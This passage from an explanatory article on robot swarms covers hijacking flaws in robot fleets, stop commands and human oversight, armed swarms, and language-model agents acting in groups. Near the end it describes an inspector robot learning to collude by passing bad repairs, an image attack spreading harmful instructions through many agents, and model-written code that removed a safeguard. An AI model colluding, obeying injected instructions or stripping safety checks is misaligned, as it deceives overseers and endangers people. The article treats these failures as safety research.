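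| Shark robot vacuums | Use one vacuum's credentials to command others in the same cloud region and, on some models, see live video and home maps | Fixed in the cloud on 20 July |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 four-legged robots | Watch the cameras, steer the robot and lock out its operator | None reported in the official advisory |
| Energize Lab companion robots | Take over what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 and read 13 million conversations | Not given |

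These are demonstrations by security researchers, and not every exposed robot was attacked. The researcher who found the Shark flaw tested it only on two vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he also saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, but he did not take over those vacuums. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

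None of these products is a swarm, but each vacuum finds its own way around a separate home, with no controller planning its route. Distributing those decisions gave no protection, because the vacuums all accepted commands through the same cloud service.

The Unitree case is closer to what could happen in a swarm. Olivier Laflamme, who found the flaw, reported that one compromised G1 could pass the attack on to another within range, though he tried this only with two robots in one room. Swarm robots must stay within range of their neighbours to work, so this kind of attack could spread through a swarm without a central service.

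More such flaws probably exist. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly reported weaknesses. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 65.5% describe flaws that someone could attack over a network without logging in. Only about half have confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

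Engineers can limit the damage in either design. If each robot has its own key, a thief who captures one can't impersonate the rest. This matters particularly for swarms, because their robots work in the open, while a central controller can sit in a locked room. Releasing an update to a few robots first gives the operator a chance to notice a bad update before it reaches the rest. Running different software on different robots would make a shared flaw less likely, but engineers would then have to verify several programs. Local collision checks like those in the drone trials could also block some of a hijacked controller's orders, if the controller can't switch the checks off.

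Removing every shared channel would also make repairs slower. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported on 17 July that the Shark flaw was still unfixed, about four months after the researcher told the company. Once the company acted, it protected the vacuums through its cloud service, so their owners did not have to install anything. The G1 repair also needed new software on the robots themselves, and nobody had verified which versions were safe when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covered the flaws in August.

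## How can people direct or stop a swarm?

In a centrally controlled fleet, a person can redirect every robot by giving the controller a new plan. A swarm has no controller to receive that plan, so an operator has to contact the robots themselves or change something they react to. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What the operator does | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
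| Broadcast | Sends the same command to every robot | A radio link to all of them | Robots that miss the command carry on |
| Steered robots | Drives a few robots that the others follow | Followers close enough to sense them | The group splits, or most robots don't follow |
| Changed surroundings or goals | Places a beacon, marks an area to avoid or moves the target | Robots that can sense the change or receive a new map | Robots with an old map ignore the change |
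| Appointed leaders | Gives an order to a robot that directs others | Robots that agree on who leads | A faulty leader misdirects its followers |

Broadcasting one signal to every robot suits robots that are too simple to take individual orders. In the online experiments described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people steered large swarms this way without special training. They did better when the screen showed only a simple picture of the swarm, and they moved objects faster by attracting the robots than by repelling them. But the same command that moves one robot away from a wall may drive another into one.

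A broadcast can also change a setting in the local rule, such as how far apart the robots stay. A small change may have a large effect on the group, as it did when the ten drones turned from a loose cloud into a school. According to *Fluidic Body* (2026), most methods let the operator choose a place for the swarm to reach or a shape for it to hold. In the paper's own method, the swarm behaves like a fluid, and the operator uses hand movements to change the fluid's properties so that the robots can flow round an obstacle or push an object.

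An operator who steers one robot relies on the others' local rules to spread the movement. In simulations, people controlled the swarm better when the followers could recognise the steered robots and copy their heading. When the robots' sensors were poor, people had better control if the steered robots looked like the rest to their neighbours and shifted the average that those neighbours followed.

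A flock also needs time to settle after each order, and a new order that comes too soon can split it. In a simulated search for targets, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands. Researchers call this benefit of waiting *neglect benevolence*. An operator who keeps correcting a swarm in an emergency could therefore make it harder to control.

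Changes to the surroundings last longer than a command, so a robot that arrives late can still react to them. The tablet interface in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lets an operator mark squares for the robots to avoid and guide nearby robots by swiping. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), people directed robots that worked together to move objects. Setting a goal through the surroundings worked better than commanding individual robots, and combining the two worked best. But the best method depends on the task. Untrained operators directing a simulated foraging swarm did better by choosing its behaviour directly than by placing beacons.

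### How many robots can one person supervise?

Someone who controls robots individually soon runs out of time. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) describes an earlier estimate of *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can control directly:

$$\text{fan-out} \approx \frac{\text{time a robot can work alone}}{\text{time the operator must spend on it}}$$

If a robot can work alone for two minutes and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can manage about eight such robots. In simulated search tests, the benefit of extra robots also levelled off at about eight, though the researchers expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

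Group commands can avoid the limit. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand, if the robots can divide the area and avoid one another without the operator's help. The effort rises when individual robots get stuck or the operator has to split the group.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested group commands in mock towns during its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders at the final exercise in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as surveying a building. A central dispatcher could choose suitable robots near the building, and each robot then planned its own route. All orders and reports went through the dispatcher, so the design was partly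 central.

The researchers estimated workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They counted 60 or more as overload. The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, but the share varied widely between shifts:

| Shift | Commander measured | Robots available | Share of estimates showing overload |
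|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | First | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | Second | 81 real and 30 simulated by the end | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | First | 31 real | None |
| 18 November, afternoon | First, sharing command with the second | 140 real and 50 simulated | None |

Overload did not simply rise with the number of robots. On 16 November, more than half of the shift's overload occurred in the first 35 minutes, while senior visitors were watching. The longest unbroken spell lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders.

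The evidence from Adams and colleagues is narrower than their firm yes to the question in their title. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. The headset prevented the researchers from measuring visual workload, so they used an average from a model of a person supervising one large drone. On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different real robots during the visit, and the total passed 100 only after simulated robots had joined. Other team members watched for danger, changed batteries and told the commander which tasks to assign. The trials show that one trained person can give orders to a group of about this size, but they are much weaker evidence that this person would notice one robot heading towards a bystander.

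The commanders still had to attend to individual robots. The first commander once had to pick out only simulated drones for launch, because the dispatcher didn't distinguish them from real ones when assigning drones, and a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Choosing robots one by one left the commanders little attention for anything else.

The commanders' information about the swarm could also be badly out of date. The first commander recalled giving orders when position reports were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres in 30 seconds.

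### How far the robots travel before they stop

Suppose 100 drones fly in a 10 by 10 grid, and each can pass messages only to the drones directly beside, ahead of or behind it. A stop command that starts at one corner needs 18 hops to reach the opposite corner, nine along one side and nine along the next. At 0.1 seconds a hop, that takes 1.8 seconds, so the last drone, flying at 5 metres per second, travels 9 metres before it receives the command.

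| How the command travels | Hops to the last drone | Delay | Distance flown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct broadcast to every drone | 1 | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Between neighbours, from the centre of the grid | 10 | 1.0 s | 5 m |
| Between neighbours, from a corner | 18 | 1.8 s | 9 m |
| Between neighbours, from a corner of a 32 by 32 grid | 62 | 6.2 s | 31 m |

The drone then has to brake. At 5 metres per second squared, that adds another 2.5 metres.

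The drones also stop at different times. If the command starts at the front, each drone begins braking 0.1 seconds before the one behind it, and the gap between them shrinks by half a metre. If a drone misses the message three times before receiving it, the gap ahead of it shrinks by 2 metres, which is more than the 1.5 metres between some of the drones in the Melbourne show. Engineers could avoid this by including a braking time in the command, so that all the drones brake together, but every drone would then fly the full 9 metres and need an accurate clock.

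### Robots that miss the command

Radio losses make these delays longer. In the outdoor collision trials, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If losses are independent and each drone passes the command on just once, the chance that the command reaches the end of a given 18-hop route is $0.6^{18}$, or about one in 10,000. If each drone repeats the command until the next one receives it, the same route takes about 30 attempts on average, or 3 seconds, in which time a drone flies 15 metres. A grid has many routes between its corners, so the first copy would usually arrive sooner.

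The operator also needs confirmation that each robot has stopped. A silent robot might have stopped and lost its radio, or it might never have received the command and still be moving. If a screen shows that 97 of 100 robots have stopped, the operator knows to look for the other three. If it shows only "command sent", the operator might not know that any are missing.

A safer arrangement for robots that lose contact is to make them stop by default. Each robot keeps moving only while it regularly receives a message to continue. The designer then has to choose how many missing messages to tolerate. With one message every half second and 60% arriving independently, the choice has these effects:

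| The robot stops after | Distance covered at 5 m/s by then | Average time between false stops for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 missed messages (2 seconds) | 10 m | 32 seconds |
| 10 missed messages (5 seconds) | 25 m | 2.2 hours |

Even with the longer limit, a swarm of 100 would have a false stop about every 80 seconds. Better radios would help outdoors, but some tasks take robots out of contact altogether. The OFFSET robots needed a line of sight to a base station and had no contact inside buildings, so a strict rule of this kind would have stopped them as they entered.

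A separate stopping device protects against cases where the stop message arrives but the robot's computer does not act on it. The US Army Research Laboratory built a wireless kill switch for tests with several drones. One operator uses mechanical switches on a ground station, and a receiver on each drone can disable that drone even if its flight controller has failed. The receiver still has to be within radio range.

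### When stopping is dangerous

Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 24 metres per second. If it was flying at 5 metres per second, it lands about 12 metres further on. Cutting the motors can prevent a drone from reaching a crowd, but may injure people if the drone is already above them.

Drones that hold position in the air don't fall, but they use battery power, and in Melbourne they could not hold position against the wind. Ordering all the drones home at once can make their paths cross. The Orlando pilot judged it safer to continue the show than to pause it. Robots on the ground can also do harm by stopping, for example if they block a fire exit or if some of the robots carrying a heavy object stop before the others.

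Operators therefore need several commands, and the robots need a default action for when no command arrives. The OFFSET commanders could stop a robot where it was, send it back to the launch area or "nudge" it out of a jam. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, drones of one older model began falling soon after the mission started at 13:31. The commander's display was not receiving position reports, and the commander could not issue orders until they resumed. The attempt to recall the remaining drones of that model began at 13:37. Adams and colleagues suspect that the wind tilted the drones beyond their configured limit. Drones programmed to land in excessive wind could have done so without a link to the commander, although they might have come down in unsuitable places.

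### A hierarchy that the robots build themselves

Zhu and colleagues' *self-organising nervous system* lets a programmer treat a group of robots as a single robot that can change shape. When robots meet, they try to recruit each other by comparing their groups' quality scores. The robot from the lower-scoring group joins the other's "brain" and brings its followers. A robot won't join another if they are in the same group or recently were. Each robot starts with a plan of the formation it should build. After recruiting a robot, the "parent" gives its new "child" a place in the group's formation, or passes it to its own parent or another child that has a more suitable place.

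Quality scores are random by default, so at first the choice of brain may be unrelated to ability. The programmer can instead tie the score to the task. In one mission, the robots had to find the widest opening in a wall. A robot that had information about both sides of an opening left its parent and set its score according to the opening's width. The group then reorganised around the robot that had first detected the widest opening, which became the new brain and led the group through.

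Each robot reports the type and position of objects it detects to its parent, which can pass the report up the hierarchy towards the brain. The brain sends back movements and positions for the formation. Robots communicate only with others nearby, so the brain has no direct link to most of a large group. A robot also uses its own sensor readings alongside its parent's instructions, and can steer round an obstacle without contacting its parent first. In an emergency, any robot can start an alert that spreads both up and down the hierarchy, so a stop command could start with any robot.

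If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and keeps the same formation and goals. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with real robots. They triggered a failure in the brain, a quadcopter, which landed on the spot, and another robot automatically took its place. When the researchers added a new quadcopter to the arena, the group recruited it to fill the vacancy.

In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues used eight real robots, a mix of quadcopters and small wheeled e-pucks. The robots' missions were to cross a field of obstacles, adjust their formation to a narrowing passage, choose an opening and recover a missing robot. Each mission had at least five trials, and the robots completed every trial. In another five trials, several robots failed permanently and were not replaced. The rest could continue if at least one quadcopter and one wheeled robot still worked, but some wheeled robots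 lost contact when the quadcopter above them failed.

In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing. The robots that still worked and were not stuck regrouped in every trial. The researchers also simulated how well groups of 5 to 250 robots could form a single hierarchy, with 30 trials at each size:

| Robots | Trials that did not settle in time |
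|---|---|
| 5 to 125 | None |
| 130 to 215 | About 5% |
| 220 to 250 | About 20% |

The time limit rose with group size, from 500 seconds for up to 125 robots to 1,500 seconds for 250. The simulations ignored the real quadcopters' batteries, which limited a run to 15 minutes (900 seconds), so a real group of 250 might do worse than the table suggests. The amount of data each robot sent levelled off once the group reached about 50, so overloaded radios don't explain the decline. Position errors grew with the group, partly because each robot positioned itself relative to only one other, so errors built up along the chain.

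### Which central weaknesses return

Replacing a leader works when the leader disappears. If a brain stays in contact but gives wrong instructions, nothing prompts its followers to replace it, and the error can reach the whole group. The followers' own obstacle avoidance would prevent some collisions, but they could still search the wrong floor. A hijacked robot could also take command by reporting a high score during recruitment.

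A central controller also brings back the delay of sending reports to one place and waiting for a decision. If the controller were at the centre of the 10 by 10 grid, a report from the farthest corner would take ten hops to reach it and the reply would take ten more, for a total of 2 seconds at 0.1 seconds a hop. Robots avoid this wait when they make decisions locally, but not when the whole group has to change its plan.

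When a group splits in two, each part has its own brain, and an operator's order to one brain does not reach the other part. The operator may not notice the split. Zhu and colleagues did not test how well a person could command the robots through a brain, because the robots in their experiments worked without remote control.

The real wheeled robots also relied on the quadcopters' cameras to detect their surroundings, so a wheeled robot outside every quadcopter's view effectively could not sense what was around it. The quadcopters therefore mattered more than the other robots even when they were not leading. A design in which every robot can be replaced as leader may still have parts it cannot work without.

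### Human control of armed swarms

People disagree about how much a person must decide before an armed swarm uses force, and whether binding law should require it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, with a person able to supervise and intervene.

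The US Defense Department's more flexible 2023 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which did not necessarily mean that a person had to approve each strike. If a weapon could not keep to the time and area its commander intended, it had to break off or get further instructions. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient.

Limits on targets, area and duration each present different difficulties in a swarm:

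- **Targets.** A person can approve each target or a whole class of targets, such as radar stations. Approving each one gives more control, but if a swarm finds 20 possible targets in two minutes, one operator has six seconds for each. Approving a class takes less time but leaves the drones to decide what belongs to it.
- **Area.** Each drone can store a boundary and check it without a radio link. This depends on accurate positions, which an enemy may be able to jam, and on someone entering the boundary correctly.
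- **Duration.** A drone needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. A long limit still allows a lot of movement, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes. It also needs a safe way to end the mission, because an armed drone that lands intact leaves explosives on the ground.

Time limits on approvals matter most when the operator cannot send a stop command. If an operator approves a strike and the radio link then fails, the operator cannot cancel it if a civilian walks into view. An approval that expires after 30 seconds would limit the danger, though it would also cancel some strikes the operator still wanted.

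If a drone in a swarm fails after an operator has approved its strike, another may take over with a larger warhead or a poorer camera. The operator may have judged the strike acceptable based on the first drone's equipment, so the approval would need to specify which drones may carry it out.

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, under a UN convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country could block an agreement.

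ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold more talks and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The governments did not commit to making it binding. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The agreement does not settle what limits on targets, area and duration a swarm would have to obey.

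Armed forces are adopting systems that let one operator control several drones. Thales, a French defence company, has begun flight trials of one called SwarmMaster, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In Ukraine, software from Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*. They do not say how many of those missions involved several drones working together.

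In the systems Fink and Westlake describe, software helps choose the best-placed drone based on its location, payload and chance of survival, while the operator assesses the drones' information, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them, so independent records of operators' decisions would be better evidence of how this works in combat.

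Fink and Westlake also say that the drones can navigate and divide tasks when communications are disrupted. This helps keep a mission going, but an operator is also least able to confirm a target or call off an attack during a disruption. They acknowledge part of the problem, warning that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail.

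## What changes when the robots learn or run on language models?

In most of the swarms described so far, an engineer wrote the local rule and can read it. Robots can also use a *learned policy*, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. The alpha algorithm is only a few lines long, and a reader can see from them that a robot with too few neighbours turns round. *CHORUS* (Doshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a model of about three billion numbers to control robots. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers when a robot will let go of a book, so engineers have to find out by testing. Model checking also becomes much harder, because the methods described earlier start from a written rule with a limited number of states.

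Training several robots together adds another problem, because what one robot learns can stop working when the others change their behavior. Suppose robots A and B often meet at a narrow crossing. B waits in 90% of meetings, so A learns that driving on usually works. B then learns that waiting wastes time and starts to wait in only 40% of meetings. A still drives on, which now blocks the crossing in 60% of meetings instead of 10%.

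In symbols, let $P_t(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability, at stage $t$ of training, that A's action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. Then

$$P_t(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $\pi_t(b \mid s)$ is the probability that B takes action $b$. The physics, $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, stays the same throughout. But $\pi_t$ changes as B learns, so A's earlier experience goes out of date.

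*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the long-term value of each action. A single learner settles on the best policy under modest conditions, but several learners whose goals partly differ can cycle and never settle.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI observed such mutual adaptation when they trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. The researchers counted six phases of strategy, each of which forced the other team to adapt. Nobody had programmed these strategies, and a safety test in one phase could have missed what the agents would do in the next.

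Engineers can stop this drift by freezing the policies before deployment, so that the robots in use behave like the ones they tested. If they later update only some of the robots, they need to test the old and new versions together.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

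*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. *EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that pass laundry to one another. One robot may let go before the next has a firm grip, or each may wait for the other to move.

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two language models that chose actions for drivers. One had learned the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although both had the goal of letting the vehicle through. Models without this training failed in two of 40.

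In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Two companies' delivery robots might share a building with too few chargers. If each robot occupies a charger before it needs one, robots with flat batteries soon block the corridor. Hammond and colleagues cite tests in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. The best models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of cases.

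*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. Suppose one robot repairs pipes and another inspects the work, and their owner rewards both for finished jobs. The inspector could learn to pass bad repairs. Competitors can also collude. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Only conflict requires robots to have different goals. It can arise even in a swarm with one owner, if the engineer rewards each robot for its own deliveries and a robot can gain by blocking its neighbour. Rewarding all the robots for the group's total deliveries removes that incentive, but makes it harder for each robot to learn which of its actions helped.

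Hammond and colleagues also list seven overlapping factors that can lead to these failures. The robot examples are illustrations:

| Factor | What it means | Example with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | Only one robot has detected that the stairs are blocked |
| Network effects | Errors spread along links, or many agents share a weakness | A wrong map passes from robot to robot |
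| Selection pressures | Training or buying decisions favour harmful habits | An operator keeps the fastest robots, which are the ones that push in |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create runaway effects | One robot's sudden stop causes harder and harder braking behind it |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | A rival company's robot agrees to leave a lift but stays in it |
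| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Robots that are too weak individually move a safety barrier together |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents | A hijacked robot passes malicious instructions to its neighbours |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. They make an exception for split-second decisions and for settings where communication takes a lot of resources. Many robot swarms routinely operate under these conditions. However, more capable models could make conflict and collusion worse.

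### Experiments with groups of language models

Groups of language models can settle on a shared convention without a leader. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, each group running a single model. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, the groups came to use a single letter, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

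The groups also developed biases that single agents did not show at the start. When agents running Llama 3.1 could choose only the letters Q and M, they first chose each about half the time, but their groups favoured M. The bias appeared after particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would therefore miss the bias.

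Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

Group size can also change the result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to give each answer for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Larger groups were more consistent, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. A test with only a few agents could therefore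 wrongly predict what a larger group will choose.

It is less clear whether very large groups can agree at all. De Marzo, Castellano and García found that a model shown its peers' opinions chooses an option with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $m$ is the balance of opinion, from −1 (all against the option) to 1 (all in favour), and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If every agent responds in this way, the balance moves towards $\tanh(\beta m)$. Near an even split, that is roughly $\beta m$, so a small lead grows only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

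*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) says large groups fail to agree because of a limit on perception, which makes $\beta$ fall below 1 as the group grows. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that $\beta$ stayed stable or rose slightly in groups of 20 to 500. The experiments used different models, so an engineer would have to measure $\beta$ for the model the robots use.

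In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) restricted which agents could meet, which is closer to a swarm's limited radio range. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the recorded probabilities of four models. With QwQ, groups took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbours as when any two agents could meet. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

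The links between agents sometimes changed the decision as well. Groups of GPT-4o agents had to settle on "tall" or "short". When any two agents could meet, "tall" won at least 99.5% of the time. With the same model and words, but only four fixed neighbours for each agent, "short" won at least 94.5% of the time.

Stubborn agents had much more influence in well-connected positions. On the most uneven network, overturning a convention typically took 3% of the agents if they had the most links, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest links. In a robot swarm, one faulty robot that relays messages between two rooms could therefore influence the group more than several faulty robots at the edges of the swarm.

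### From text to robots with bodies

These experiments are better evidence about what to test in robots than about how robots will behave. In the letter game, any shared letter earns the same points, so no choice is wrong. Robots can agree on a wrong choice, such as leaving through a blocked door, but they will soon detect that it is blocked, and those sensor readings may lead the majority to change its choice. Robots can also agree too late, after they have already collided.

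The results are harder to apply to moving robots because movement changes which robots are in range of each other. Passaro and colleagues found that, for one pair of words, groups always reached agreement in two sparse networks with fixed neighbours, but never did when the neighbours changed before every exchange. Moving robots fall somewhere between these extremes.

Reaching agreement might also take too long. On one network, the slowest groups that reached agreement typically needed 281 rounds, or about 560 exchanges per agent. At one second per exchange, that would take more than nine minutes, and the quadcopters in the self-organising hierarchy experiments could fly for only 15 minutes.

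*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) describes tests that are closer to robotics. Agents on a grid flock, forage or move objects while detecting only their immediate surroundings and sending short messages to nearby agents. But the agents still act in rounds, so the tests leave out much of the timing problem that real robots face.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable" because the models behave inconsistently. Engineers should therefore not assume that a robot swarm can tolerate 16% stubborn members. They should test robots in groups of several sizes, with different radio ranges, and with a few faulty robots in the best-connected positions.

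### Language models that write code for a swarm

Engineers have also used language models to write new code for a swarm while it works. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) gave robots the task of moving forward in a square formation, but no code for avoiding obstacles. The robots worked under a temporary leader, in the self-organised hierarchy described earlier. When the leader stopped making progress, it sent a description of the robots, the task and the obstacles to an outside language model, DeepSeek R1. The model returned new code, which the leader installed and the robots passed from neighbour to neighbour.

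The researchers demonstrated this with six real robots and ran 20 simulated trials with 34 robots and 15 obstacles. The simulated robots completed 17 trials, or 85%. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly range from about 62% to 97%.

In the three failures, the language model's new code solved the immediate problem but removed the safeguard that let the leader detect stuck robots, so the group left some behind. The network had delivered the change to every robot. Any safety proof for the old code would no longer apply. Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich suggest a stricter separation between code that can change and code that cannot. Collision checks and stop commands would belong in the fixed part.

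Later systems use language models to help people direct swarms. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), a model writes code on demand for a person's preferred way of controlling the robots. *CommandSwarm* (2026) turns spoken or written commands into behaviour trees (branching plans of action) and accepts only actions on an approved list. Such a list stops a model from inventing an action, but an approved action can still be dangerous in the wrong place, such as "move forward" at the top of a staircase.

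### Language models that control robots directly

In 2026, two research groups put a *vision-language-action model* on each robot in a team. Such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Liu and colleagues used three two-armed robots, each with its own computer. The robots passed laundry along a line, loaded and moved a box, and positioned a flexible bundle of wires. To train them, the researchers recorded about 50 hours of people doing tasks together while wearing the same cameras and sensors as the robots. They ran each control method 30 times on each task:

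| How the robots were controlled | Average success |
|---|---|
| Written local rule | 18.9% |
| Learned policy on each robot, no messages | 42.2% |
| Learned policy on each robot, plain messages | 50.0% |
| One central model with every robot's observations | 58.9% |
| EgoSwarm policy on each robot, with structured messages | 72.2% |

The EgoSwarm robots exchanged messages about things such as their relative positions and contact with shared objects, and gave less weight to old or unreliable information. They succeeded 65 times out of 90, compared with 53 out of 90 for the central model, though the difference could partly be chance. Distributing control may not be the reason they did better. Robots that acted separately but exchanged plain messages did worse than the central model, so EgoSwarm's better use of information probably mattered more.

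When the researchers deleted 30% of messages and delayed the rest by an extra tenth of a second, the average success rate fell only to 66.7%. Each robot updated its movements 30 times a second, so these models avoid the long delays of text conversations. But the robots still failed more than a quarter of their tasks under normal conditions, and the success rates do not measure danger to people nearby.

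The robots tested by Doshi and colleagues exchanged no messages. Each robot ran a copy of the same model and reacted to what its cameras showed of its teammates. Teams of three completed a moving task in 90% of trials. The researchers also report better results than with a central model, which has to wait for the slowest link each time it combines the robots' observations. However, their method needs a clear view of teammates, so they chose ways of doing each task that kept the relevant teammate visible to at least one camera.

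### One model, identical copies or different models

An engineer who wants to use such models in a group has three main options:

| | One model commands every robot | Identical copies act separately | Different models act separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Every robot's observations, while links work | Each robot's own, plus any messages | Each robot's own, plus any messages |
| Coordination | One joint plan | Usually the same habits | Habits may clash |
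| A misread scene | Can affect every robot | Likely to affect all with a similar view | Less likely to affect all |

Doshi and colleagues found that giving every robot the same model helped. They moved one robot's arm sideways during a book handover and tested whether the other robot could follow. The other robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with the shared model, and in 9 of 20 with a model trained only on its own recordings. With the second model, it often reached for where the book would normally have been. The shared model had learned from both robots' views of each handover, so the result is stronger evidence for training robots on one another's views than for requiring the robots to be identical.

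The drawback of identical copies is correlated error. Suppose three robots vote on whether a doorway is open, and each model mistakes glass for an opening 2% of the time. If identical copies have the same view, they all make the same mistake, and voting does not help. If three different models make independent mistakes, the probability that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012$$

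or about 0.12%. Using different models would then prevent about 1.9 failures per hundred decisions, but would lose that advantage if it caused more than 1.9 extra failures from miscoordination. In the driving test, the failure rate rose by 72.5 percentage points. That is an extreme case, because the researchers had deliberately trained the models on opposite conventions, and a rule given to both drivers could have prevented most of the failures.

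The example also assumes too much independence between different models, since developers train them on much of the same data. Identical copies also rarely have exactly the same view. The real difference in shared errors would therefore probably be smaller than in this example.

The number of robots that fail together also matters. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 makes a mistake 2% of the time. If the robots ran different models with independent errors, about two would typically be wrong at once. If they ran identical copies of one model and saw the same thing, all 100 would be wrong on 2 occasions out of 100, and none would be wrong on the other 98. The average is the same, but 100 robots making the same mistake could block every exit at once.

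Attacks can spread through identical copies in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which one malicious image spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the group's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. Short radio range would slow the spread through a swarm but would not remove the weakness the robots share.

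For robots that lift or carry things together, the evidence favours a shared model, because miscoordination is frequent and immediate. The safety check should then use something other than that model, such as a written braking rule with a separate distance sensor. If the check can only stop a robot, making it different adds little miscoordination, although false alarms will still interrupt the work.

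### Should safety research focus on groups?

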